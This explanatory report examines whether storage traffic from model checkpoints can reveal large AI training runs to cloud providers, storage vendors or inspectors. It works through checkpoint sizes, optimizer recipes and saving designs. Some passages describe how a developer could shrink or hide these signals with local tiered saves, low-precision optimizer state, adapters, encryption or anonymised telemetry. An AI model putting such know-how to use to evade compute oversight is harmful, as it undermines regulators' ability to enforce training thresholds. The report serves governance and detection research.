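# Checkpoint writes as a sign of AI training: what storage traffic reveals about a run, and how well it can be hidden

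## What a checkpoint is and who can see it being written

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything a machine-learning training run needs to resume after stopping: the model's weights, the internal state of the training algorithm and some bookkeeping. Large runs save one at regular intervals. For the biggest language models, each copy takes up several terabytes, and many end up on storage that the whole computing cluster shares. Whoever operates that storage can measure the writes as they arrive without reading the files. The operator may therefore be able to tell that someone is training a large model, and perhaps roughly how large it is.

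Interest in detecting training runs comes from rules that apply only above a certain size. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) from October 2023 until it was rescinded in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Later proposals for national and international rules use similar thresholds. Such a threshold does little if only the developer can tell that a run is happening. Rahman and Tajdari argue that registering chips and tracking their locations does not solve this, because the regulator still has to find out what the chips are doing.

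### What a run holds in memory and why it saves it

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights. During training, the weights sit in the memory of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, often thousands of them. At each step, the GPUs run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual text, and compute the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error. The training algorithm then makes the changes. Adam, the best known of these algorithms, sizes each change using two running averages that it keeps for every weight, one of recent error signals and one of their squares. These averages are called the optimizer state, and they usually take up more space than the weights.

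A run that restarted from the weights alone would have to rebuild those averages from nothing and would drift from its earlier path. A restarted run also needs its place in the training data, or it will repeat some text and skip other text. ByteDance's checkpoints therefore contain parameters, optimizer state, the state of the dataloader (the program that feeds text and images to the GPUs) and miscellaneous metadata, according to production records that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks*. The five runs they examine most closely used between about 4,000 and 20,000 GPUs. Each saved a checkpoint of roughly 1 to 10 terabytes every 200 or 500 steps.

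A weights-only save leaves out the optimizer state. It is enough to run the model, and developers publish or deploy this kind of save, but they can't resume training from it exactly.

The first reason for saving is that hardware breaks. All the GPUs in a large run work in step, so one failed part can halt the whole run. Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, cites a 405-billion-parameter model whose training on 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs was interrupted every 150 minutes on average. If interruptions come at random at that rate, the chance of a day without one is about 1 in 15,000, and runs of this kind last for weeks. Without checkpoints, the run would in practice never finish. With a save every 15 minutes, which Lockwood thinks reasonable at that scale, the run loses an average of seven or eight minutes of work per interruption, plus the time it takes to restart.

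Developers also save checkpoints for reasons other than recovering from failures. Gossman, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns*, mention making way for a more urgent job, working within time limits on shared machines, studying how a model changes as it learns, and backing out of an unstable stretch of training. ByteDance tests recent checkpoints on separate clusters, often in another data centre, while training goes on. Its engineers have found that the usual measure of training error can look healthy while the model is already losing abilities, and they can return the run to an earlier checkpoint after a bad test result. This testing matters more to an outside observer than failure recovery does, because it needs a copy that other machines can reach, while a run could recover from many failures with a copy that never leaves the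 training servers.

### Where the copies go

A training run can save checkpoints to two kinds of storage. Node-local storage is the memory and solid-state drives inside the training servers (a node is one server). Shared storage is a file or object store that all the servers reach over a network. Writing straight to shared storage would leave expensive GPUs idle for too long, so large runs commonly save to node-local storage first and then copy the checkpoint to shared storage in the background, which storage engineers call draining. According to Lockwood's summary, Microsoft's Nebula software saves a checkpoint to the server's own memory, then to a neighbouring server's drive, and finally to an object store, which protects against the loss of several servers at once and keeps old checkpoints for rollback. An operator of shared storage sees only the last of these copies.

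The volume of a save depends on the model and hardly at all on the number of GPUs. A large run usually trains several identical copies of the model, called data-parallel replicas, each on different data, and combines their results at every step. Since the replicas agree after every step, only one replica's state needs saving, and the servers can divide the job so that each writes a different piece, or shard. In ByteDance's large text-only run, each server read about 607 gigabytes of checkpoint data when the job started but wrote only about 7 gigabytes at each save. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the removal of duplicates from the writes. An overseer can therefore learn about the model's size from the volume of a save, at some 14 to 16 bytes per parameter by Lockwood's estimates, but almost nothing about the total computation behind it, which is the quantity used in thresholds like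 10^26 operations.

Checkpoints share the storage with other traffic from the same run. Reading text data adds little, which Lockwood puts at a few terabytes per trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Writes can add much more. ByteDance's developers sometimes also save the logits, the raw prediction scores that the model produces at each step, for debugging. In the large text-only run this came to about 2 gigabytes per server per step, so between one checkpoint and the next a server wrote some 400 gigabytes of logits and 7 gigabytes of checkpoint. On those figures, a 26-second save would roughly double the write rate while it lasted, instead of raising it from near zero as an observer might have expected. Logit saving is often switched off in stable runs.

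### What encryption leaves visible

Storage systems routinely record volume, rate, timing and capacity, but not the content of the files. AWS's *How to use Amazon FSx for Lustre CloudWatch metrics* lists the measurements for a file system that Amazon's cloud division runs for its customers. They include bytes read and written, operation counts, the number of connections from client machines and free space. The figures arrive in near real time, and AWS keeps them for 15 months, according to AWS's *Monitoring with Amazon CloudWatch*.

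All of this stays visible even if the customer encrypts every checkpoint before writing it. The encrypted file is about as long as the original, arrives at the same moment from the same servers, and fills the same space. Encryption does hide the values of the weights, the design of the model, the number format and, strictly speaking, any proof that the file is a model rather than a backup or the saved state of a climate simulation. The operator also loses the file names if the customer scrambles them. AWS reports how much space compression saves, but that small clue disappears too because well-encrypted data does not compress. Encryption that the storage service itself applies to its disks protects against stolen drives and removes nothing from the records.

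### Three observers

The cloud provider is in the best position to see checkpoints being written when it runs the storage as a service. It then has all the measurements above, even if the files are encrypted, and can match them to a customer and the servers that customer rents. It loses much of this when the customer rents bare servers and installs its own file system on their drives, because the counters for bytes written, client connections and free space then belong to the customer. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that on such "bare metal" machines the customer is responsible for all the software, while the provider still controls the network. So the provider could count how much data passes between which servers and when, even if the data is encrypted. But training servers exchange large amounts of data at every step, so the provider would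 have to work out which machines are acting as storage and separate the checkpoint writes from the rest. It also could not directly measure how full the drives are.

The company that made the storage system is a less obvious observer. Vendors monitor their products remotely to catch faults. VAST Data's *Configuring Call Home Settings* explains that the company, whose systems serve many large AI clusters, collects logs, performance measurements and small regular status reports. *About VAST Uplink* adds folder names, user names and the network addresses of client machines, and states that no data stored by customers ever goes to the company. NetApp, another vendor, gives a similar assurance. A VAST customer can have names and addresses replaced with meaningless labels, or switch the reporting off. The labels hide who is writing but not how much or when, and since an address becomes something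 like "ip-1", a reader of the records could presumably still count the machines.

*A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training* reports 931 training jobs that Lockwood, who works for VAST, identified from this vantage point, using storage records from 22 clusters at four cloud providers. VAST has no view of the GPUs in these clusters. A vendor can evidently see across providers that would not show each other their records. However, VAST already knew that all the clusters were for training, so the result helps show that storage records can distinguish runs within a training cluster, but says much less about whether they can distinguish a training cluster from others.

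An outside inspector, from a regulator or under a treaty, starts with neither kind of access. If the operator hands over its storage records, the inspector gets the same volumes, times and client counts, but cannot tell from the records alone whether they are complete. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) consider how to inspect an operator with something to hide. They argue that logs on the chips, taps on the network between them and interviews with staff all require trust in the operator's hardware or personnel, whereas a power meter clamped onto an incoming cable does not. They do not list storage records, but by the same reasoning these would also require trust, because the counters run on machines in the operator's building.

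The reliability of storage records therefore depends largely on who is under suspicion. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant, who controls only the software on rented machines, from an operator of the hardware, who controls everything. If the suspect is a tenant using provider-run storage, the records are about as reliable as the provider, but if the suspect is the operator, it supplies the records about itself. A developer that owns its data centres, as many do, is also the operator.

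### Whether storage writes are on the list of signs

*Governing Through the Cloud* is the natural place to check whether anyone has counted checkpoint writes among the signs of training, since it covers what a cloud provider could learn about a customer's work from information it mostly already has. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to stand out by occupying tens of thousands of AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) and keeping them busy at a fairly constant level. They also expected data to move within and between servers in patterns that match the known ways of dividing up a model, with little passing to or from the internet during the run. Cloud companies told them in six interviews that providers often already collect such measurements to improve their services.

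An appendix to the paper goes into more detail, with ten attributes that a provider might observe:

- the hardware that the customer requests, and the hours of use
- power draw
- network traffic between servers, and within them
- how heavily the accelerators' cores and memory are working
- counts of operations at each numerical precision
- changes to the weights in memory
- the settings of the training run, and the training dataset

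Heim and colleagues think a customer would find the first two measurements nearly impossible to fake, but could distort most of the others with some loss of efficiency.

Neither list includes storage writes or checkpoints. The closest mention is in a passage on estimating how much computation a customer has used, which notes that providers meter data entering and leaving a cluster. The metering is used there to find out whether machines elsewhere took part in the same run, and it would not record a checkpoint that stays on storage inside the cluster. A later survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), reuses the indicators for power, network traffic, core utilisation and memory bandwidth.

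Heim and colleagues offer their features as examples, so the omission of storage does not mean they rejected it. One entry in their appendix comes close to the idea. They observe that training has to change the weights, so a provider that could watch the weights being overwritten in an accelerator's memory would have a sign that is hard to avoid, but they add that this is not currently possible. A periodic checkpoint is a much coarser trace of the same activity, but it is written to equipment that already counts the bytes.

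## How many bytes each parameter adds to a checkpoint

The size of a full checkpoint is close to a simple product:

size = bytes per parameter × total number of parameters

In the usual way of training a large language model, each parameter adds 14 bytes to a checkpoint. This figure is a convention, and it varies because developers choose which numbers to save for each parameter and how precisely to store them. Some choices reduce the total to 10 or 8 bytes.

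### Where the 14 bytes come from

Most large models train in mixed precision. The GPUs do most of their arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each and are fast to process. They use 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes each, where rounding would do harm, such as when updating the weights. In BF16, the most common 16-bit format for training, a change smaller than about one part in 500 is lost to rounding, so a weight could receive thousands of small updates in the same direction and never change. The training software therefore keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight, applies the updates to that copy, and rounds the result to get the 16-bit weight for the next step.

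The rest of the 14 bytes goes to Adam's two running averages. Write w for the weight and g for its gradient, the error signal from the current batch of text. Leaving out a correction that matters only early in a run, Adam computes:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below 1, η sets the size of the step, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Engineers call the averages m and v the first and second moments. The gradient needs no place in the checkpoint, since the next batch produces a new one. With both moments in 32 bits, the sum is:

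2 (16-bit weight) + 4 (master copy) + 4 (first moment) + 4 (second moment) = 14 bytes

At 14 bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters has a checkpoint of 5.67 terabytes. Saving only the weights, in 16 bits, takes 0.81 terabytes, a seventh as much. The rest is optimizer state, which storage engineers usually take to include the master copy of the weights. *Storage Requirements for AI* (Cardente, 2024) divides the total the same way, with 2 bytes for the weight and 12 for "optimizer and other state".

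### How others arrive at 12 or 16

In a post about its checkpoint compression software, NVIDIA counts only 12 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 8 for the two moments and 2 for the gradient, with no master copy. That fits a run that updates its 16-bit weights directly and also saves its gradients, although a run that saves between steps doesn't need them. A developer could also get to 12 bytes by saving only the master copy and the two moments, because rounding the master copy recreates the 16-bit weights exactly.

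Lockwood gives 16 bytes per parameter as a rule of thumb and refers readers to the memory that training requires. That memory also holds gradients, and a 16-bit gradient adds 2 bytes to the usual 14, which is presumably where the 16 comes from. The figure is a safe guide for someone buying storage, who loses little by overestimating. In *The Guts of Large Language Model Checkpointing*, Lockwood and Kartik (2024) put the weights of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, at about 350 gigabytes, and write that gradients, optimizer state and the rest increase the state in memory "by 7x". That gives 14 bytes per parameter if the total is seven times the weights, or 16 if seven times the weights is added to the weights themselves.

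The difference matters when inferring a model's size from the volume written. A 5.67-terabyte checkpoint would belong to a model of about 354 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, or about 473 billion at 12.

### Measured checkpoints, layers and width

The best check on the sum comes from a group at Argonne National Laboratory and the Rochester Institute of Technology, who trained real models and looked at what the software saved. Maurya, Underwood and colleagues (2024), in *DataStates-LLM*, ran five models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on the Polaris supercomputer, using the DeepSpeed training software with Adam. Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026), in *DataStates-LLM*, an extended version of the work, break down the checkpoints of the three smaller models:

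| Model | Weights (16-bit) | Optimizer state (32-bit) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 5.8 GB | 35 GB | 6.0 |
| 7 billion | 13 GB | 82 GB | 6.3 |
| 13 billion | 25 GB | 148 GB | 5.9 |

Under the usual recipe, a checkpoint should hold 12 bytes of optimizer state for every 2 bytes of weights, a ratio of 6. This ratio is a better test than dividing each size by the parameter count, because a count like "7 billion" is rounded. If each weight takes exactly 2 bytes, the full checkpoints come to 13.8 to 14.6 bytes per parameter. Random seeds, settings and other bookkeeping add less than 0.1 GB even to the largest of the three.

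Both versions of the study also relate checkpoint size to a language model's number of layers and its hidden width, which is the length of the list of numbers each layer outputs for every token. Most of the weights are in matrices whose numbers of rows and columns both grow in proportion to the width, so the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the width. Doubling the number of layers therefore makes the checkpoint about twice as large, and doubling the width makes it about four times as large.

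This rule predicts the measured sizes fairly well. The 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and the 13-billion-parameter model has 40 layers and a width of 5,120, so the larger model's checkpoint should be 1.95 times as large. In the table, it is 1.82 times as large. Between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, the rule predicts a factor of 2.7 and the table shows 2.3. Part of that gap probably comes from the smaller model's vocabulary table, which grows with the width and not with its square. But the layers and the width increased together in all five models, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of either, and the rule rests mainly on counting the entries in the matrices.

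Maurya and colleagues also found that the checkpoint came to 10 to 15 gigabytes per GPU at every model size. They trained a single copy of each model and gave the larger models more GPUs, from 4 for the smallest to 80 for the largest. The steady figure per GPU shows that DeepSpeed divides the work evenly, not that checkpoints grow with the cluster.

### Why more GPUs or more data leave the size alone

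Adding data-parallel replicas does not make a run's checkpoints larger, because only one replica's state needs saving, but it does change which processes write which data. Lockwood, in *MLPerf Storage*, examines each file in a simulated checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model from MLPerf Storage, an industry benchmark for storage systems. The simulation has 512 processes, one per simulated GPU, arranged as two replicas of 256. Only the 256 processes of one replica write weights, but all 512 write optimizer state, because the software has already split that state between the replicas without duplication. This produces 1,032 files of weights and 512 of optimizer state.

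With four replicas there would be 1,024 optimizer files, each half as large, so the total size would be the same. The rules of MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, allow participants to increase the number of processes by adding replicas. Each process then has less data to write, while the model and optimizer state stay the same size. An observer can therefore learn about the run's layout by counting files or writers, but has to add up the bytes to learn about the model's size.

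The amount of training data has no effect on checkpoint size either, as VAST Data's *A Checkpoint on Checkpoints in LLMs* points out. Training overwrites the same weights and moments at every step, so after ten trillion tokens a run holds as many numbers as it did after its first batch. The checkpoint also records the run's place in the dataset, but for text this record is tiny compared with the model. A run's first and last full checkpoints are therefore almost the same size, as long as the developer keeps the same model and recipe.

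### The sizes in MLPerf Storage

The current version of the benchmark, 3.0, had its results published in September 2026. It writes synthetic checkpoints modelled on Meta's Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and on an invented model with roughly a trillion. *The MLPerf Storage Benchmark and Lustre* (Wilson and De Salvador, 2026) gives the checkpoint sizes as 105 gigabytes, 912 gigabytes, 5.29 terabytes and 18 terabytes, the same as in version 2.0.

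Dividing the first three sizes by the parameter counts gives about 13 bytes per parameter, one fewer than expected, because the sizes are in gibibytes (GiB) rather than gigabytes. A gibibyte is 2^30 bytes, 7.4% larger than a gigabyte. Storage software often counts in gibibytes, and people often write "GB" for both. *MLPerf Storage*, a guide from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), shows the 8-billion-parameter checkpoint taking 19.6 seconds to save at 5.34 GiB per second, which makes 105 GiB. In decimal units the three checkpoints are 113 gigabytes, 979 gigabytes and 5.68 terabytes, or 14.0 to 14.1 bytes per parameter. Lockwood's breakdown of the 405-billion-parameter checkpoint lists 755 "GB" of weights and 4,533 "GB" of optimizer state, which convert to 2.0 and 12.0 bytes per parameter.

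The size of the largest checkpoint is less certain. MLCommons gave it as 15 terabytes when it introduced the test, including 13.2 terabytes of optimizer state, but its results page, *MLPerf Storage*, lists 18 terabytes. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* puts the model at 1.25 trillion parameters and reports that the fastest system in the latest round wrote at 877.52 GiB per second for 17.74 seconds, which comes to about 15,570 GiB, or 16.7 decimal terabytes. The layer dimensions in Wilson and De Salvador's slides imply about 1.18 trillion parameters if the invented model has the same kind of layers as the real Llama models. At 14 bytes each, those parameters would take up about 15,400 GiB, close to the amount written in the test. The 15-terabyte figure therefore looks right if it really means thousands of gibibytes, but the 18-terabyte figure remains unexplained.

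None of this is independent evidence for the 14-byte recipe, because the benchmark's designers chose what data it writes. Lockwood also harshly criticizes the benchmark's realism, mainly because it doesn't allow checkpoints to be written in the background while training continues. The measurements from Polaris are stronger evidence, but they too come from researchers who used a standard recipe with standard software.

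### Recipes that save less

Storing the weights in fewer bits makes little difference to the size of a full checkpoint. Some developers train with 8-bit weights, but NVIDIA notes that the optimizer state stays in 32 bits whatever the precision of the weights. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights saves one byte of the usual 14 per parameter, though it halves the size of a checkpoint that contains only the weights.

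Changes to the optimizer shrink a checkpoint much more. Muon, a newer training algorithm for the large matrices inside a model, keeps one moment for each weight instead of two. With that moment and the master copy in 32 bits, each parameter takes 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 bytes. The average across the model is slightly higher, because developers generally still use Adam for the vocabulary tables and a few other parts. In the benchmark's 8-billion-parameter model, the input and output tables make up about 13% of the weights, which would bring the average to about 10.5 bytes. The tables raise the average less in bigger models, because the matrices between them grow much faster.

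A developer can also keep Adam but store its moments at lower precision. With two 16-bit moments, each parameter takes 2 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10 bytes, the same as with Muon, so an observer can't tell the two apart by checkpoint size. With 8-bit moments, each parameter takes 8 bytes, plus a small allowance for the scaling factors these formats need. Each checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model would then be 3.24 terabytes. An observer who assumed the usual 14 bytes per parameter would estimate that the model had about 231 billion parameters.

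### Fine-tuning

The constant breaks down altogether when a run trains only part of a model. This is common in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further for a particular purpose and often freezes most of its weights. A frozen weight never changes, so it needs neither a master copy nor moments and takes up only its own 2 bytes. If a model has N parameters in total and the run trains T of them with the usual recipe, then:

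size = 2N + 12T

When the run trains every parameter, T equals N and the formula again gives 14 bytes per parameter. When it trains half of them, the average is 8 bytes.

Adapters can shrink checkpoints even more. An adapter is a set of small matrices that a developer adds alongside the frozen weights and trains instead of them. Since the original weights don't change, the software can save only the adapter, at 14 bytes per adapter parameter. If a developer fine-tunes a 405-billion-parameter model with a one-billion-parameter adapter, each checkpoint could be as small as 14 gigabytes, compared with 5.67 terabytes for training the whole model. In storage records, the run would look like the training of a very small model.

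### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Developers therefore quote both the total number of parameters and the number active for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters in total and about 37 billion active.

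Checkpoint size depends on the total number of parameters, not just the active ones. Across a large batch of text, practically every expert receives some tokens, so its weights and moments change. Even an expert that received none would have to be saved, since the resumed run may send it tokens at the next step. At NVIDIA's 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3 is 7,490 GiB, or 8.0 terabytes. Counting only the active parameters would give less than half a terabyte. NVIDIA calculated the 7,490 GiB from the parameter count and did not measure DeepSeek's own files, which would have been smaller if, for instance, DeepSeek stored its moments in 16 bits.

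An overseer can infer even less about a run's computation from its checkpoint size when the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. At 12 bytes per parameter for both models, DeepSeek-V3's checkpoint is about 1.7 times as large as that of a 405-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token. But DeepSeek-V3 needs only about a tenth of the computation per token, because computation depends mainly on the number of parameters used.

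The table below gives each recipe's uncompressed size, using a 405-billion-parameter model as the example. For a mixture-of-experts model, the bytes per parameter apply to the total parameter count.

| What the checkpoint holds | Sum | Bytes per parameter | 405-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual Adam recipe plus 16-bit gradients | 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 | 16 | 6.48 TB |
| Usual Adam recipe: 16-bit weights, master copy, two 32-bit moments | 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 | 14 | 5.67 TB |
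| Adam with 8-bit weights | 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 | 13 | 5.27 TB |
| Adam without the 16-bit weights | 4 + 4 + 4 | 12 | 4.86 TB |
| Adam with 16-bit gradients and no master copy (NVIDIA) | 2 + 4 + 4 + 2 | 12 | 4.86 TB |
| Muon with a 32-bit moment | 2 + 4 + 4 | 10, or slightly more | 4.05 TB |
| Adam with 16-bit moments | 2 + 4 + 2 + 2 | 10 | 4.05 TB |
| Adam with 8-bit moments | 2 + 4 + 1 + 1 | 8 | 3.24 TB |
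| Weights only, in 16 bits | 2 | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| Adapter of one billion parameters, saved alone | 14 per adapter parameter | about 0.03 | 0.014 TB |

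## How a save travels from GPU memory to shared storage

The model and the training recipe determine how many bytes a checkpoint contains. How those bytes appear in storage records depends on the route they take from the GPUs. The same 5.67 terabytes can arrive in one minute or fifteen, and the GPUs may sit idle for all of that time or almost none of it.

### One save, step by step

A save starts just after the training algorithm has updated the weights. All the GPUs have to save their state from the same step, because weights from one step would not match optimizer state from the next. The simplest way to ensure this is to halt training until the copy is finished. Maurya and colleagues point out that the weights and optimizer state stay constant while the GPUs process the next batch and compute its gradients, which takes up most of each step. Their checkpointing software, DataStates-LLM,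 copies the state during that time and halts training only if the copy is still running when the next update is due.

The copy goes from each GPU to its server's main memory, mostly over connections that the GPUs don't use to exchange data, so it disturbs training very little. The software then has to serialize the checkpoint, which means turning its contents into a plain stream of bytes. A checkpoint consists almost entirely of tensors, large arrays of numbers that are already in this form, but the standard save function in PyTorch, a widely used training library, processes them anyway. In a test by Maurya and colleagues, this processing took about 22% of the saving time.

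The checkpoint goes from server memory to shared storage either directly or by way of the server's own drives. DataStates-LLM wrote directly to shared storage on the Polaris supercomputer and set aside 80 gigabytes of memory per server as a buffer. The buffer could hold about one checkpoint, so a new save had to wait if it was still full.

The last stage is the commit, when the software records which piece of each tensor is in which file and declares the checkpoint complete. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at ByteDance that collects this metadata in one global file. In PyTorch, all the processes synchronize before the checkpoint counts as complete. If a server fails before that, the run can't resume from the new checkpoint, although the storage records still include the bytes that arrived.

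### When the GPUs wait

Checkpointing software follows one of three designs:

| Design | The GPUs wait until | Burst on shared storage |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | the whole checkpoint is on shared storage | one per save |
| Asynchronous | the copy is in server memory, or not even that long | one per save, while training continues |
| Tiered | the copy is in server memory or on a local drive | one per drain, with several local saves in between |

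The best side-by-side measurements of the synchronous and asynchronous designs come from Maurya and colleagues, who timed one GPU's part of a save for a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared DeepSpeed's default method, which is synchronous, with two asynchronous programs, TorchSnapshot and DataStates-LLM:

| Stage | DeepSpeed | TorchSnapshot | DataStates-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata and serialization | 3.9 s | 0.03 s | 0.02 s |
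| GPU to server memory | 1.9 s | 1.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Server memory to shared storage | 16.1 s | 11.5 s | 3.8 s |
| GPU waiting time | 21.9 s | about 1.3 s | about 0.02 s |

Each waiting time in the last row is the total time of the stages that block training in that design. DataStates-LLM can delay training further if its copy to server memory isn't finished when the next update is due.

The time a save holds up training may have little to do with the burst of writes to storage. PyTorch tested its own checkpointing software, PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint, on Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, using 432 NVIDIA H200 GPUs and Google's cloud storage. The first version was already asynchronous, but each save still held up training for 18.5 seconds. Reusing the first save's plan, which sets out what each process will write, cut this to 5.5 seconds. Moving the background work into a separate process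 and reserving a fixed area of server memory for the copy cut it to 1.5 seconds. Yet the whole save took about 126 seconds before these changes and about 135 seconds after them. At 14 bytes per parameter, the average write rate fell only from 45 to 42 gigabytes per second, a difference the storage operator would hardly have noticed.

The same test included saves to storage inside the training servers. These local saves held up training for 2.3 seconds and took about 47 seconds in total, even though each server wrote larger files because the software did not remove duplicates. None of this traffic needs to reach shared storage, but PyTorch advises developers to still send some copies there in case a server fails. If a run saved locally every five minutes and copied one checkpoint to shared storage every hour, an observer of shared storage would see only one in twelve saves.

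Huawei's cloud division combines server memory and shared storage in a system called AITurbo, which its customers use for real training jobs. *Fast Cloud Storage for AI Jobs via Grouped I/O API* (Hao, Yao and colleagues) describes how AITurbo confirms each save twice, once when the data is in server memory and again when it is on shared storage. Training can continue after the first confirmation. On test clusters of up to 64 accelerators, checkpoints took 25 to 133 seconds to save when the software wrote directly to Huawei's ordinary cloud storage. With AITurbo they took 2 to 23 seconds, but those times cover only the copy to server memory. AITurbo then copies the data to shared storage in the background, unless the developer wants the checkpoint only for recovery and skips this step.

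### Why the total stays the same

The number of bytes written in a burst equals its average write rate times its duration. Asynchronous saving lets the GPUs resume training sooner but doesn't change what they save, so it changes the burst's rate and duration but not the total bytes written.

Developers who save synchronously have good reason to pay for fast storage, because the GPUs sit idle during the save. Asynchronous saving removes most of that wait, so developers can use slower storage, which can be much cheaper. On Huawei's cloud, storage with a bandwidth of 80 gigabytes per second costs 16 times as much per gigabyte as storage with 1.6 gigabytes per second.

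But an asynchronous burst can also be higher than a synchronous one. DataStates-LLM wrote with several threads at once, so it sent the same amount of data to shared storage about four times as fast as DeepSpeed (in 3.8 seconds rather than 16.1). Developers also have reasons to finish a drain quickly even when no GPU is waiting for it. Wan and colleagues mention that a failure during a slow drain sends the run back to an older checkpoint, and that tests of the new checkpoint can't start until it has arrived. Compared with open-source alternatives, their ByteCheckpoint system shortened the GPUs' waiting time by a factor of 54 on average and the whole save by a factor of about six.

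A checkpointing system's design can change how much data a whole run sends to storage, because it affects how often developers save. Maurya and colleagues trained a model for 50 steps in 195 seconds with DataStates-LLM while saving every second step. TorchSnapshot took 208 seconds while saving only every tenth step. A developer who switched from TorchSnapshot to DataStates-LLM could save five times as often without slowing training, and would then send five times as many bytes to storage. Tiered saving reduces the total, since most saves never leave the training servers.

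### Duration, interval and overlap

Three quantities describe the timing of checkpoint writes on shared storage. The duration is the time one drain takes. The save interval is the time between the starts of successive drains. The overlap is the share of the interval during which a drain is under way:

overlap = duration / interval

The average write rate during a drain is the checkpoint's size divided by the duration. Since the duration equals the interval multiplied by the overlap, storage that has to keep the overlap below a chosen limit needs at least this much bandwidth:

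minimum write bandwidth = size / (interval × overlap)

Lockwood uses this formula to work out how fast a cluster's storage should be. One of the runs in VAST's storage records, from October 2025 or earlier, had an estimated 800 billion parameters. Its checkpoints reached shared storage every 40 minutes, and the median drain took 3.6 minutes, so the overlap was 3.6 / 40 = 9%. At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of this model is 11.2 terabytes. The required bandwidth is then:

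11.2 TB / (40 min × 0.09) = 11,200 GB / 216 s ≈ 52 GB/s

This is an average over the drain, and the rate may have been higher at times. If the drain had filled the whole 40 minutes, 4.7 gigabytes per second would have been enough. At any slower rate, the drain would not have finished before the next was due to begin.

Apart from rounding, the 52 gigabytes per second is a measured volume divided by a measured time, so it doesn't depend on the assumption of 14 bytes per parameter. VAST could not look up the model's parameter count, so Lockwood grouped the writes into runs, took a typical checkpoint size for each run, and divided it by 14 to estimate the number of parameters. Multiplying that estimate by 14 gives back the size that VAST observed. The parameter count of 800 billion is less certain and could be anywhere from 680 to 920 billion, given Lockwood's estimated error of 15%.

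Almost all the large runs in VAST's survey had a median overlap below 10%. ByteDance's runs appear to have had even less overlap. Chen and colleagues give the time per save, the number of steps between saves and the time per step for five runs. The large text-only run saved for about 26 seconds every 200 steps, or every 27.6 minutes, an overlap of 1.6%. The other four runs had overlaps between 0.8% and 4.5%. These times come from the training software, so someone watching the storage system might measure slightly different ones.

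The length of a burst doesn't reliably indicate how much data is being saved. In ByteDance's large text-only run, each server took 26 seconds to save 7 gigabytes, while in a smaller multimodal run (one that trains on images or video as well as text) each server took 107 seconds to save 1.4 gigabytes. Total write rates also vary widely. The large text run's full checkpoint was 5 to 10 terabytes, so saving it in 26 seconds works out to roughly 190 to 390 gigabytes per second. Wan and colleagues report that, in earlier ByteDance jobs, saving a 175-billion-parameter model from 4,096 GPUs took 200 seconds on average, which is about 12 gigabytes per second if each parameter takes 14 bytes.

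The height of a burst also doesn't necessarily show how fast the storage can write. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examines a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs on which the Korean company Upstage and its partners trained a 102-billion-parameter model. The cluster's VAST storage could write 250 gigabytes per second, but the save bursts averaged 40, or 16% of that. During the bursts, requests piled up in the network file software between the servers and the storage, which suggests that the delay was at least partly there. The companies involved also found a storage bottleneck that appeared with about 60 servers but not in tests with two to four, so a small trial may not show what bursts will look like in a large run.

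### Many writers, many files

The GPUs all finish a training step together, so their servers start writing at nearly the same time. Hao and colleagues call this grouped writing and treat it as a basic feature of AI jobs. They examined file sizes in a large cloud provider's AI cluster and found that most reads and writes involved more than a gigabyte. Checkpoint files range from hundreds of megabytes to tens of gigabytes, and the software mostly writes each one from beginning to end. A storage operator would therefore typically record many servers sending long, continuous streams of data.

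A single checkpoint usually consists of hundreds or thousands of files, according to Gossman and colleagues. Even the 7-billion-parameter model that Maurya and colleagues trained on eight GPUs produced 156 files. One GPU's share was 20 files containing 106 tensors, which ranged from 8 kilobytes to 3.5 gigabytes. TorchSnapshot cuts large tensors into 512-megabyte pieces and gives each piece its own file. At that size, an 11.2-terabyte checkpoint would need more than 20,000 files.

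The small tensors hold very little of the data but can account for many of the requests. In one of ByteDance's multimodal checkpoints, over 60% of the tensors were smaller than 16 kilobytes. Gossman and colleagues found that some checkpointing programs send a separate write request for every item, however small. When they combined small items into larger writes, they achieved up to 3.9 times the write speed of DataStates-LLM. An observer who counts requests may therefore reach very different conclusions from one who adds up bytes. A software update could also change the number of requests even if the model stays the same.

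Creating all these files loads the part of the storage system that tracks file names and locations. At ByteDance, which keeps its checkpoints in the HDFS file system, large numbers of requests could overload the master server that does this job. A sudden rise in file operations is therefore another sign of a save, though a weaker one when the software packs many tensors into a few files.

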